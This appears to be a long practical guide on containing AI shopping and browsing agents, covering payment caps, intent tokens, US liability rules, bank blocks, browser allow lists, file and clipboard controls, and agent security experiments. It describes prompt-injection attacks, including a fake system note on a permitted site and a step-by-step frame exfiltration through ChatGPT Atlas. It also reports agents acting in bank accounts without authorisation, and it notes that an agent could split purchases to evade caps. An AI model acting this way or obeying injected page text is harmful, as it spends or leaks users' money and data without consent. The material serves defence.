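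An agent can get around a limit on individual charges by splitting its purchases. If it placed a $200 order every three minutes, it could spend $4,000 in an hour. The shop may also split an order. If it ships the toner and the paper separately, it may charge for each parcel, and a single-use card would cover only the first charge. A card locked to one merchant, with a cap on total spending, avoids both problems.

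Refunds can give an agent more to spend. If the issuer adds refunds back to the cap, an agent can spend $200, return the goods and spend the $200 again. If a shop refunds in store credit, the agent can spend that credit without a card. Refunds to a closed virtual card may take longer to arrive, so it's worth asking the issuer how it handles them.

A $200 cap doesn't stop a fake shop from charging $180 for toner it never sends. A merchant lock prevents this if the manager chooses the shop in advance, but a card that locks to the first merchant that charges it could lock to the fake one. On a marketplace, the lock may restrict payments only to the marketplace, not to the independent seller behind a listing. ConsumerAffairs reports the Federal Trade Commission's advice to search for a seller's name alongside words such as "complaint" or "scam". The manager can do this once and give the agent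 the approved seller's exact name.

There is no direct evidence of how often caps fail in these ways when an agent is doing the buying.

### How a payment token carries the customer's approval

Card companies are building systems in which an agent pays with a token tied to a particular instruction. Visa calls its system Intelligent Commerce, and Mastercard's is Agent Pay, as ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) notes. American Express published its design, Intent Intelligence, in October 2026. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes how it works:

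1. A program records the customer's instruction and its limits, such as the merchant and the maximum budget.
2. The customer proves who they are and approves that record.
3. The system creates an ID for the record and a "Proof of Intent Token" that represents its main limits.
4. In exchange for the token, the agent gets a payment credential to use at checkout in place of the card number. The approved limits apply to this credential.
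5. When a purchase request arrives, the ID and token help to check that it matches what the customer approved. They can also serve as evidence in a later dispute.

The customer can also set an expiry date and conditions, according to etailment's *American Express* (2026). For example, an agent could buy travel insurance only after it has booked the flights, or buy a product when it comes back into stock.

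| Party | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Customer | Whether the recorded instruction matches what they asked for |
| American Express | Whether the agent and the customer are genuine, and whether the payment fits the approved limits |
| Shop | Whether the payment goes through and, in a dispute, whether the order matches the approved instruction |

According to Fortune (2026), American Express will give payment credentials only to verified agents and will authenticate customers before they use an agent. But it was still developing the service that registers agents when it announced its developer tools in April.

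Suppose the manager approves spending up to $200 on toner at one shop until December 8. American Express could refuse a $250 charge or a payment to another shop. But if the agent buys $190 headphones at the approved shop, the payment may go through, because in an ordinary card payment the issuer sees the merchant and the total but not the items. American Express is developing a way to share what is in the basket, which could reveal the error.

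The record can also be wrong from the start, because a page can manipulate the agent before the agent writes down the instruction. The customer may then be approving the attacker's choice, so the second step protects them only if they read the record carefully.

Someone could also reuse an old approval, which is called "replay". *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, a guide from the consultancy Reply, recommends tying each payment to an amount, currency, merchant and time window, and adding replay protection. Without that protection, an approval for one $200 order might be used to pay for two.

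Few people can use these systems yet. ABC Money reports that American Express told the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 that Intent Intelligence had no live integrations. Mastercard's *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce* describes a live agent purchase made with the bank ING and the payments company Worldline. Visa's *Agentic commerce* lists identity, intent and the allocation of liability among the areas where payment infrastructure has to evolve. The office can't set up such a token by itself, because the agent's developer and the card company both have to support it. A virtual card already limits the amount, merchant and date, but it doesn't prove what the customer approved.

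### Who bears a loss in the United States

Two federal rules cover most consumer payments. Regulation E applies to debit cards, prepaid cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, and Regulation Z applies to credit cards. Both limit a customer's losses from unauthorised payments. An agent complicates this because the customer gave it permission to pay for something, though perhaps not for what it bought.

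Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, excludes transfers started by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", which can be a debit card, a PIN or another means of making transfers. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, states that if a consumer lets a family member or co-worker make transfers and that person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

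The consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer also depends on how quickly they report it. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, gives the limits as $50 if the consumer reports the transfer within two days of discovering it, $500 within 60 days, and no cap after that. A consumer who reports a $900 theft the next day therefore loses at most $50, but loses the full $900 if an agent overspends by that amount and the rule for family members applies.

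Regulation Z protects cardholders more. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. If someone without authority orders goods online using only the details printed on the card, the issuer can't make the cardholder pay anything. But Regulation Z has a similar exception for a family member or co-worker who was allowed to use the card and exceeded that permission.

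It isn't clear how either exception applies to agents. Customers could be held liable because they handed over a card and allowed purchases, as they might with a co-worker. But the rules refer to a "person", and an AI model isn't one, although a court might treat the company running it as the person. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* states as fact that banks wouldn't owe a refund, because the customer shared access voluntarily. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members would benefit from that reading, says only that consumers may be liable. Users should still plan on paying for an agent's ordinary mistakes.

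Regulation E's commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud. This may not cover prompt injection, because an attacker who tricks an agent into paying may never obtain the card or the login. Regulation Z's commentary also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which seems closer to what happens in a prompt injection. A credit card may therefore offer better protection, but the point is unsettled.

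| What happened | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with no permission makes a payment | $50, $500 or no cap, depending on when the consumer reports it | At most $50, and nothing if the thief used only the card details online |
| The agent buys more than the customer allowed | The customer may owe everything until they notify the bank | The customer may owe everything until they notify the issuer |
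| A web page tricks the agent into paying | Unclear | Unclear, but the wording is more favourable |

Regulation Z also lets a consumer withhold payment for a credit card purchase if they have tried to resolve a dispute with the shop and failed. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and take place in the consumer's home state or within 100 miles of their address. Where an online purchase took place depends on state or other law. The right to withhold payment helps if the shop sends broken toner, but probably not if it sends exactly what the agent ordered, because the consumer can use only the claims they have against the shop.

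The office has less protection than a consumer would. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, and the right to withhold payment covers only consumer credit. Regulation Z's $50 limit protects organisations too, but a company that gets 10 or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms.

Card networks go further than the law and promise cardholders that they won't be liable for unauthorised payments. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that under the networks' rules, the card's issuer usually refunds the customer first. The issuer can then pass the loss to the merchant's bank, and ultimately to the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the customer authorised the purchase. Merchants have no accepted way to show this when an agent placed the order, which gives them a reason to block agents.

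If an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer should stop the agent, ask the shop for a return and tell the bank or card issuer that the agent no longer has permission to pay. Under both rules, this notice can limit the customer's liability for later purchases. ConsumerAffairs advises keeping a record of the instructions, spending limits and approvals, and describing accurately what the customer authorised and what the agent did. Reporting an ordinary wrong order as theft would be a mistake.

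### The United Kingdom and Europe

The United Kingdom hasn't settled the question either. Laurence Booth, who runs the British payments company Trust Payments, told ABC Money that UK payment and dispute rules largely assume a person makes and authorises the purchase. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk decision-makers at online retailers. Most were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

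According to Reply, European rules on customer authentication require an agent's purchase to be tied to a specific amount and payee, or to fall under a mandate the customer has already authorised. Permission to spend up to €200 at a named shop fits this requirement better than an instruction to "buy whatever the office needs". This requirement doesn't determine who should pay if the agent buys the wrong item from the right shop at an approved price.

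### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

American Express announced in April 2026 that it would protect customers from charges caused by an agent's mistake. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would credit customers when neither they nor the merchant had made an error. Kiplinger describes the protection as already available, but American Express promised it "in the future" in its own announcement.

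To qualify for the protection, the customer must authorise a registered agent, and the agent must send American Express the customer's authenticated instruction. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the customer must also first start a return with the merchant where possible. The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges the error directly caused. Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. American Express can change the terms at any time.

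An agent that only types an American Express card number into a checkout page wouldn't meet these conditions. Even if the agent is registered, a claim would be much stronger if the user had given it a product code and a price limit rather than asking for "good toner".

*American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Musat, 2026) reports that American Express would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud, not as an agent error. The company also plans to protect merchants from chargebacks for agent errors. If the system works as described, American Express would absorb some losses that would otherwise fall on the customer or the merchant.

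### Banks restrict agents

Six banks warned in September 2026 that agents could increase fraud, scams and disputes. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) lists them as ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. They worry that agents may ask for customers' card details and enter them directly into websites, or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved. They also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority they gave and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

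In October, Axios reported that major US banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Axios reporter Madison Mills said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password. Axios also found evidence of agents apparently acting without customers' authorisation, such as one that called a bank to complain without first asking the account holder.

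Reuters separately confirmed that major banks were blocking agents, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. One of its sources cautioned that an agent's activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer voluntarily shared the login. There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money through this activity. The banks may still be right to act early, since they can struggle to tell whether an agent is following its user's wishes. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that a senior bank official told Axios this was a problem.

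IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* and Gulf News describe the restrictions at several firms:

| Firm | What it does |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents that use customers' logins |
| Citi | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions, but allows read-only access through approved providers |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access to customers' accounts |
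| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking outside agents, though it says it hasn't seen rogue ones |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents and is developing a connection that can't move money |

The Blaze (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi have also changed their terms to make customers responsible for mistakes by agents they allow to access their accounts and handle funds. A consumer credit card agreement can set the customer's liability below the Regulation Z limit but not above it. The new terms are therefore likely to matter most where the law is open to dispute, such as over whether the customer gave the agent authority. Anyone setting up an agent should read the current agreement for each account and card it will use.

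Some sellers also restrict agents. The Blaze reports that Amazon and Kohl's block outside agents and that United Airlines has blocked unauthorised agents from booking flights.

### The case for supporting authorised agents

David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued after the Axios report that banks should support agents acting for their users. He said that sharing a login with an agent is different from a cyberattack, though he acknowledged it may break a bank's terms. He cited American Express's connection to Meta's agent, Muse, as a good example because users can grant, limit and revoke the agent's access. He called read-only access a sensible interim step and said banks should be more careful about full access through the user's own login.

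In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, a commentator named Crone argues that banks need to bring AI models into their own systems or lose customers to services such as ChatGPT. Robinhood and Coinbase already let agents manage money. But PYMNTS found that only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay, so banks probably have some time to design that integration well.

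Blocking agents may also make customers less safe. If a bank offers no approved connection, a customer may share a password anyway, giving the agent far more access than it needs. Blocking may push payments to other systems too. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees could use new payment systems, including some based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections.

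An approved connection lets the bank identify the agent and enforce a limit that the agent can't change. Read-only access works well for checking a balance or reviewing spending, but an agent can't use it to pay for toner. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, argues that a person should stay involved whenever money leaves an account. A bank could do this by letting an agent prepare a payment and asking the customer to approve the amount and payee in the bank's own app, where a manipulated web page can't change what the customer sees.

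## Restricting sites, downloads, uploads and the clipboard

An agent that can't pay for anything can still type a customer list into the wrong website or download a file that infects an office computer. Information enters and leaves its browser through the pages it visits, the files it downloads or uploads, and the clipboard. Few tasks need all of these channels, so whoever sets up the agent can block the ones a task doesn't need.

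| Task | Sites | Files | Clipboard | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | The page's own site | None | No | Scroll |
| Downloading a report | The report's site, and sometimes a sign-in or file-storage domain | One download, into a temporary folder | No | Click and scroll |
| Submitting a form | The form's site, and the address that receives the form | None, or one prepared upload | No | Click, type and scroll |

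None of these tasks requires the clipboard, because the agent can type anything it has read. Copying is useful mainly for long passages, which the agent would retype slowly and perhaps with errors.

### Four places to put a site rule

Suppose the office manager wants the supplies agent to visit only the shop's site. The manager can say so in the agent's instructions or use an allow list, which blocks every site not on it. The browser, the program that executes the agent's actions, or the network can enforce the allow list.

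| Where the rule is | What happens at a forbidden site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The model usually stays away | Text on a web page can override it |
| The browser | The page doesn't load | Other programs on the machine can still connect |
| The program that executes actions | The program refuses the action | A click doesn't show where a link leads |
| The network | The connection fails | It usually covers whole domains, not single pages |

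An instruction telling the model which sites it may visit isn't enforced, because a prompt injection can lead the model to ignore it. Ordinary software can enforce the restriction by comparing each address with a list, and the result doesn't depend on what the model has read. OpenAI tells developers to keep an allow list of sites and actions and block everything else. It says instructions to the model complement these controls but don't replace them.

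Instructions are still worth writing because they can express things an address can't, such as "ignore the reviews" or "don't sign up for the newsletter". They also save the agent from wasting time on pages that won't load.

In Chrome, an administrator can block every site by setting the policy URLBlocklist to "*", then list the exceptions in URLAllowlist. Google's *Allow or block access to websites* explains that the allow list takes precedence but works only if the blocklist has at least one entry, so setting URLAllowlist alone blocks nothing. After restarting Chrome, the administrator should check at chrome://policy that both policies have the status "OK" and the right values. Google recommends a separate control for Chrome's own settings pages because blocking them by hand can cause unexpected problems.

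Google describes these lists as basic and suggests a filtering proxy, a server that all web traffic passes through, for stronger control. A rule on the network covers every program on the machine, including a second browser or a script the agent has written. Companies that rent out hosted browsers often provide such rules. Developers can also cut the connection completely. OpenAI's sample desktop container can't reach any outside site. For tasks that need the internet, OpenAI recommends allowing connections only to the sites the task requires.

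An allowed service can still let an agent get around the restrictions, as the shared software-download service did for OpenAI's agents. Before adding a service to the list, it's worth checking whether it can fetch pages or forward data for its users, as translation sites and link previewers often can.

An allow list doesn't suit some tasks, such as comparing hotels in an unfamiliar city, because the agent has to visit sites nobody has thought of in advance. A blocklist of prohibited sites is more practical, and Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* calls it a good starting point, though less secure than an allow list. An attacker can register a new domain in minutes that no blocklist will include. For open-ended research, it's probably better to leave browsing unrestricted and remove the agent's access to accounts and files.

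### Building the list

Even a simple purchase can involve several domains. The shop might use one for its pages, another for signing in and a third for product images. A person can find the ones that matter by doing the task by hand:

1. Block everything except the shop's main domain.
2. Go through the whole task in the agent's browser.
3. When something fails, note the blocked address and find out who runs it.
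4. Add the address only if the task can't finish without it.
5. Sign out and repeat, because an expired session may lead to a different domain.

Links often pass through a tracking address before they reach the product page. If that address isn't on the list of allowed sites, the link fails even though its destination is allowed. Redirects can also lead to sites that aren't on the list, because some sites have pages that forward visitors to whatever address appears at the end of the link. The rule therefore has to check every address along the way. Some automation tools check only the first, so the program should also compare the browser's current address with the list before each action.

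Allowing a sign-in domain can let in far more than a login page. Google's example of an allow list includes google.com. The example only illustrates the format, and copying it would be a mistake because in Chrome that entry also covers addresses such as docs.google.com, where anyone can publish a document or a form. The agent could read an attacker's document and type private data into the attacker's form without leaving the allowed sites. If a shop uses Google for signing in, accounts.google.com may be the only Google address the list needs.

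If a person always signs the agent in, the agent never needs to act on the login page. The browser must still load that page, but the program can block all of the agent's clicks and keystrokes while the page is open.

Rules for single pages are less reliable than rules for whole sites. Google warns that if an administrator blocks a site but allows one page on it, users might still reach other content there. One reason is that many sites load new content into an open page, so the browser has no new address to check. Limiting the role of an agent's account is a better way to keep the agent out of one part of a site.

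### Strangers' text on permitted sites

An allow list limits which sites the agent reads, but not who wrote the text on them. Allowed sites may contain customer reviews, comments on code or advertising. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, an attacker needed only the ability to post such content. The researchers wrote instructions that looked like help with the user's task, such as a fake system note recommending another website "for a more complete analysis". Their attacks worked 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal, and one stole files from the user's computer. They tested four agents from 2025, including OpenAI's Operator, and newer agents are better defended.

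An allow list would stop an agent from following that note to the attacker's website. It wouldn't stop the agent from following an instruction to do something on the permitted site, such as posting a message in the user's name. Anthropic advises users to avoid sites that carry content from unknown people, but the supplies agent can't order toner without opening the shop. The manager can give the agent direct links to the product pages, so it sees fewer listings. If the shop loads its reviews from another company's domain, leaving that domain off the list may prevent the agent from seeing them.

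Pages can also contain other pages. A frame is a window inside a web page that shows content from a different site, such as an advertisement or a payment form. Browsers normally keep the two apart under the same-origin policy, which prevents one site from reading another's content. An agent that sees the whole screen can read both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used this to steal data through ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode:

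1. The user opened the attacker's page, which contained a frame showing another site.
2. The user asked the agent to summarise the page.
3. Text on the page instructed the agent to include the frame's content and enter the summary into a form.
4. The form submitted itself, and the attacker received the data.

The attack works only if the other site lets itself be framed and its cookies still work in the frame. A malicious advertisement in a frame can also steal from the page around it. The researchers found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet met the conditions for such an attack if a prompt injection succeeded.

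A program that checks only the address bar would miss a frame loaded from another site, because the frame's address never appears there. A rule that covers every request the browser makes would catch the frame, but it also blocks harmless images and scripts from other domains. A shop's page may lose its "Add to basket" button until someone adds the right domain to the allowed list.

### Chrome's limits on its own agent

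Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how the browser can create the list itself. In Chrome's design, the browser keeps two sets of sites for each task. The agent can read pages from sites in the read-only set, but can click and type only on sites in the read-writable set. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from any other site.

This split greatly reduces the routes by which data can leak. Suppose a task involves 10 sites. If the agent can type on all of them, it could carry data from each site to any of the other nine:

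10 × 9 = 90 routes

If an agent can read all 10 sites but type on only one, data can leak between sites by nine routes, all leading to that one site. An agent that collects ingredients from nine recipe sites and fills a basket at one supermarket could therefore leak data only to the supermarket.

Data can also leave in a web address. If an agent opens a link that leads to an attacker's site and ends with a phone number, the attacker gets the number as soon as the browser requests the page. OpenAI counts opening such a link as sending the data. Parker reports that Chrome uses a fixed check, not a model's judgment, to limit addresses written by the model to known public ones.

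A separate AI model decides whether each new site is relevant to the task, including when a page redirects the browser automatically. The model doesn't see the content of web pages, so an attacker can't use that content to manipulate it directly. Unlike a fixed list of allowed sites, it can handle tasks that no administrator foresaw. But it might approve the wrong site, and nobody can review its decisions in advance. For a monthly order from one shop, a fixed list is simpler and easier to check.

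Chrome's first version was also less strict than the design, because it tracked only the read-writable set. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in tests about two months later that Chrome's agent met the conditions for stealing data from frames. Google pays researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of these boundaries, but Parker gives no figures on how many attacks the boundaries stop.

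Administrators can also set their own limits. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists three policies for Gemini's agent: GeminiActOnWebSettings, GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs and GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs. They are meant to control the agent's browsing, so employees can still use sites that the agent can't. According to the same page, the agent isn't available to users whose accounts an organisation manages, but Google Cloud has announced it for eligible business users in the United States, so it may be on for some managed accounts.

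Anthropic lets administrators on its Team and Enterprise plans set allow lists and blocklists, and recommends a restrictive allow list for organisations with sensitive data. If an organisation has turned on Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, Claude in Chrome can't open any site until an owner permits specific sites or changes the default.

### Downloads

A download can bring in malicious software or a document containing a prompt injection. It can also put private data on a machine where other programs can read it. The supplies agent can usually place an order without saving any files. Anthropic tells developers not to give an agent download access unless its workflow requires it.

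Chrome's DownloadRestrictions policy controls downloads. According to Google's *Prevent users from downloading harmful files*, the value 3 blocks all downloads, while 4 blocks files and addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service has flagged as dangerous. Google recommends 4 for most organisations and 3 only for special cases, such as, in our view, an agent that never needs to download files. Safe Browsing checks for harmful software and sites, so the value 4 would probably let through an ordinary PDF containing hidden instructions for the agent.

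Even when set to block all downloads, the policy still allows "Save page as" and printing a page as a PDF. Edge has a policy with the same name, values and exceptions, but Microsoft's *Allow download restrictions* states that the policy doesn't apply to a profile signed in with a Microsoft account.

Some tasks exist to fetch a file. If the agent has to download the shop's monthly statement, the office manager or an administrator can contain the download like this:

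1. Create an empty folder inside the agent's isolated environment, and don't share it with the real computer.
2. Make it the browser's only download location. In Chrome, the policy DownloadDirectory does this.
3. Turn off automatic opening. In Chrome, this means leaving the policy AutoOpenFileTypes empty and using a profile in which nobody has chosen "Always open files of this type".
4. After the agent stops, check that the folder contains one file of the expected type and roughly the expected size.
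5. Copy out that file and delete the folder.

DownloadRestrictions sorts files by how dangerous they seem, so it can't be set to allow only spreadsheets. A person or a program has to apply that rule in step 4. The file's full name matters because Windows normally hides the extension, so "statement.csv.exe" can appear as "statement.csv". Even a genuine CSV file, which is plain text, may contain formulas that a spreadsheet program will run. Importing the columns as text avoids this.

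Developers who control the browser with Playwright, a common automation library, can refuse downloads by setting `accept_downloads` to false. Stopping a temporary container, like the one in OpenAI's example, discards the files inside it, but screenshots saved on the host computer remain. OpenAI requires the agent to ask the user immediately before it installs or runs anything newly downloaded.

Anthropic's browser agent asks for confirmation before downloading a file. This helps with unexpected downloads, but the person sees the request before anyone has looked inside the file, so the temporary folder is useful even when someone approves every download.

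### Uploads

A manipulated agent on someone's everyday computer could attach tax returns, contracts or photographs using the file picker, the window that an upload button opens.

Administrators can turn off the file selection window in Chrome, Edge and Firefox with a policy called AllowFileSelectionDialogs. According to Microsoft, setting it to false makes Edge show a message instead and act as though the user had clicked "Cancel". Mozilla's *AllowFileSelectionDialogs* lists the same setting for Firefox 124 and later. To keep data from leaving and malware from getting in, the security company Tenable includes disabling the window in a checklist for Chrome, *4.3 Ensure 'Allow invocation of file selection dialogs' is set to 'Disabled'*.

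In Mozilla's *Implement AllowFileSelectionDialogs policy on Chrome*, a developer reports that the policy also stops "Save as" from working in Chrome and disables the keyboard shortcuts for opening and saving. For the supplies agent, this closes the "Save page as" gap in DownloadRestrictions. The developer adds that people on Windows can reach system commands through the file window, which is another reason to block it. In Edge, the policy applies to the whole browser, so someone who shares that browser with the agent can't upload files either.

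AllowFileSelectionDialogs also can't permit one folder and block the rest. When a task needs an upload, the simplest alternative is to make sure the agent's environment contains only the file it should send. To attach a purchase order to a form, for example, the manager can put a copy in an otherwise empty folder and share that folder with the virtual machine as read-only. The agent can then browse anywhere in the file window without finding anything else worth sending.

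A developer can narrow this further by having the program handle the upload. When the agent asks to attach "the purchase order", the program supplies only that file, without opening a window. The program should also check which site will receive the file, since it could still go to the wrong one. If the user approves the upload in the original request, the request should name the file and the site.

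An agent that controls a whole desktop may be able to send a file even when the file window is blocked, by dragging the file onto a web page or by opening it and typing its contents into a text box. Keeping private files out of the environment prevents this too.

### The clipboard

People copy passwords, account numbers and private messages, then forget that the text is still on the clipboard. If the agent runs in a virtual machine that shares a clipboard with the user's computer, it can paste that text into a web page.

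A shared clipboard can also carry altered text from the virtual machine to the user's computer. If the manager copies a supplier's bank details from the virtual machine into a payment form, and the agent has replaced the account number, the payment goes to someone else. A programmer who pastes a command from the agent's machine into their own takes a similar risk.

Virtual machine programs usually have a setting for clipboard sharing. VirtualBox, for example, offers "Disabled", "Host to Guest", "Guest to Host" and "Bidirectional", where the host is the real computer and the guest is the virtual machine. "Disabled" is the best choice for a high-risk workflow. Windows Sandbox, a temporary Windows desktop, shares the clipboard unless the user turns off ClipboardRedirection in its configuration file. With sharing off, the user needs another way to move text, such as a file in the shared folder.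 This is slower, but the user has to choose deliberately what to move.

An agent working in someone's own desktop session uses that person's clipboard. An agent working as a separate Windows user may not have its own clipboard, so this is worth checking. Microsoft's newer session containers each have their own clipboard.

Browsers have a separate permission that lets a website's code read the clipboard. In Chrome, setting the DefaultClipboardSetting policy to 2 stops sites from asking for it. A page then can't read copied text by itself, but the agent can still paste it into a text box with Ctrl+V. Chromium also has a DataControlsRules policy and a CopyPreventionSettings policy, which blocks copying from chosen sites. According to Google Cloud, Chrome Enterprise Premium, a paid service, can restrict the uploading, copying and pasting of sensitive data.

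These restrictions work better against people than against agents. Having to retype a customer list instead of copying it discourages most people, but an agent can quickly retype any list it has read. Clipboard limits therefore protect whatever the user has copied elsewhere, but not text the agent has seen. Protecting that text requires limiting the sites the agent can read or the places it can type.

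### Limiting clicks and keystrokes

The program that executes the agent's actions can also restrict what it does on a permitted page. OpenAI's developer guide includes a small example in which the model has to find the pickup details for a parcel. The page is fictional, with one control labelled "Show pickup details". OpenAI calls the code that carries out the model's actions a driver, and this one permits almost nothing:

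1. The program starts a browser without passing on the computer's environment variables, which can contain passwords and keys. It blocks every request the page makes and fills in the page's text itself.
2. The model asks for a screenshot, and the driver provides one.
3. The model proposes a click. The driver accepts it only if it uses the left button, involves no other key and falls inside the rectangle around "Show pickup details".
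4. Just before clicking, the driver checks again, in case the page has moved since the first check.
5. The details open. The program confirms this from the page itself, then prints the locker number and pickup code beside the model's answer.

The driver blocks typing, scrolling, dragging and key presses. The program also stops after six requests to the model. If someone hid an instruction in the page telling the model to send the pickup code to a stranger, the model couldn't type the code, and the browser couldn't contact the stranger's site. The model could still report the wrong code, but the person would see the correct one next to it.

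Another of OpenAI's examples allows typing. The model has to make a visitor badge for Mira, and the program accepts only the text "Mira" in the name box and a click on "Create badge". It would reject "Mira" followed by a phone number.

These examples partly solve the problem that a click is just a pair of coordinates, because they connect each permitted action to a particular control. The developer can then enforce a rule such as "don't buy anything" on a page they know. For the supplies agent, the program could allow the search box, the quantity field and "Add to basket" but refuse "Place order".

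This approach is harder to use on real websites, which are much larger and change often. A driver for the parcel page has to recognise one control, but a shop might have dozens, and a redesign could leave the agent unable to order until someone updates the rules. Checking a rectangle can also fail, because a page could place a different button on top of the permitted one. Such narrow limits make most sense for a short task that repeats on the same few pages. For tasks where every possible action is known in advance, OpenAI offers a tool called Decisions, which limits the model to choosing from a fixed list.

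Limits on actions are harder to enforce when the model writes scripts, because approving a script as a whole doesn't control each action in it. OpenAI tells developers to put permission checks inside the functions the script has to use, and to run the script in a disposable container or virtual machine. Hiding parts of Python from the script isn't a secure barrier.

Developers can use the excluded_predefined_functions setting in Google's tool to remove actions such as "navigate", which opens a web address, or the action that presses key combinations, including those for copy and paste. Google Cloud lists different action names for different models. The key combination action is "key_combination" in Gemini 3 Flash and "hotkey" in Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a developer who changes models has to update the setting. Removing only "hotkey" leaves separate actions for holding down and releasing a key,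 which might achieve the same result. An agent without "navigate" can also still click a link. The program that carries out the actions should therefore refuse unwanted ones itself, even if the developer has excluded them in the setting.

A desktop agent's actions can stay within its limits and still have effects that those limits don't cover. In an example from Anthropic, Claude makes a permitted click on an emailed link in a permitted program, and the operating system then opens the link in the default browser, Chrome, without the user's approval.

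In the parcel example, the same click would be harmless because the browser can't contact any site. On someone's everyday desktop, the link might open in a browser signed in to their accounts. Opening it could confirm a subscription, or give an attacker any private data in the URL. Adding Chrome to Claude's list of blocked apps probably wouldn't help, because that list only applies to Claude's own requests to use an app, and here the email program opens Chrome.

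The limit has to apply to the browser that opens the link. If the email program runs in a virtual machine, an administrator can set the default browser there to one that has no saved sessions and allows only a short list of sites, and can restrict the machine's network to the same sites. Clicking a link would still open a browser window, but any other site would fail to load.

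## Testing the setup before relying on it

If an administrator sets Chrome's URLAllowlist but forgets URLBlocklist, the supplies agent will still order toner from the shop, so months of successful orders won't reveal that it can also open every other site. To find the mistake, someone has to try things the agent shouldn't be able to do.

The experiments described here give some idea of what working limits achieve and what drawbacks they have, but none measured the effect of giving an agent its own account at a website or removing a saved card. They test related limits, often on agents that call named tools such as "send_money" instead of clicking on a screen.

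### Experiments on tool-calling agents

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) reports the test that most resembles a limited account. Five small AI models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with planted text meant to divert them. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next request, then submitted it with a credential that allowed everything and with others that allowed only what the task needed. With the broad credential, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% of cases for the most resistant model and 37.8% for the least resistant, but it carried out none with the limited credentials.

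The experiment is useful because it shows that a limit can prevent harm after the model has already failed. The limits didn't make the models any harder to fool, since the requests were identical, and zero is the result a correctly enforced limit should produce. But in an earlier pilot, a limited credential let an agent make the same legitimate payment twice because the rule didn't count payments.

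In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) also measured whether agents could still do their work. Their system offers an agent mostly read-only tools. When a step needs a more powerful tool, a second model checks the request. They tested the system with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
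|---|---|---|
| No limits | 24.3% | 71.1% |
| Simple tool filter | 4.6% | 62.8% |
| AgenTRIM | 2.3% | 77.1% |

The simple filter stopped most attacks but also kept the agent from completing some ordinary tasks. AgenTRIM avoided that problem, though it took about 1.85 times as long as the unprotected agent and cost twice as much. It also tracks the agent's progress, and the agent completed fewer tasks without that part, so narrower access probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

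Most of the attacks that still succeeded told the agent to visit a website, and this attack worked about half the time. Betser and colleagues had classed opening a page as low risk. Their simulated website did no damage, but a real one could collect private data contained in the address the agent opened.

A spending cap has a similar gap. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with a $500 limit could pay $499 when its user asked it to pay $100. In the paper's system, PAuth, each online service works out from the user's request exactly which calls to expect. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest item under $80. The bank releases the money only if the shop's signed records show that the item was within budget and in the basket, and that the payment matches the basket's total.

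The researchers wrote 634 calls that departed from the user's task, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. PAuth stopped all of them and asked the user. When requests were fully specified, it ran all 100 legitimate tasks without asking. With the original wording, it ran only 71 without asking, so vague requests lead to more interruptions. The researchers did not test PAuth against attackers trying to beat the system. Real shops and banks would also have to adopt PAuth before the office could use it.

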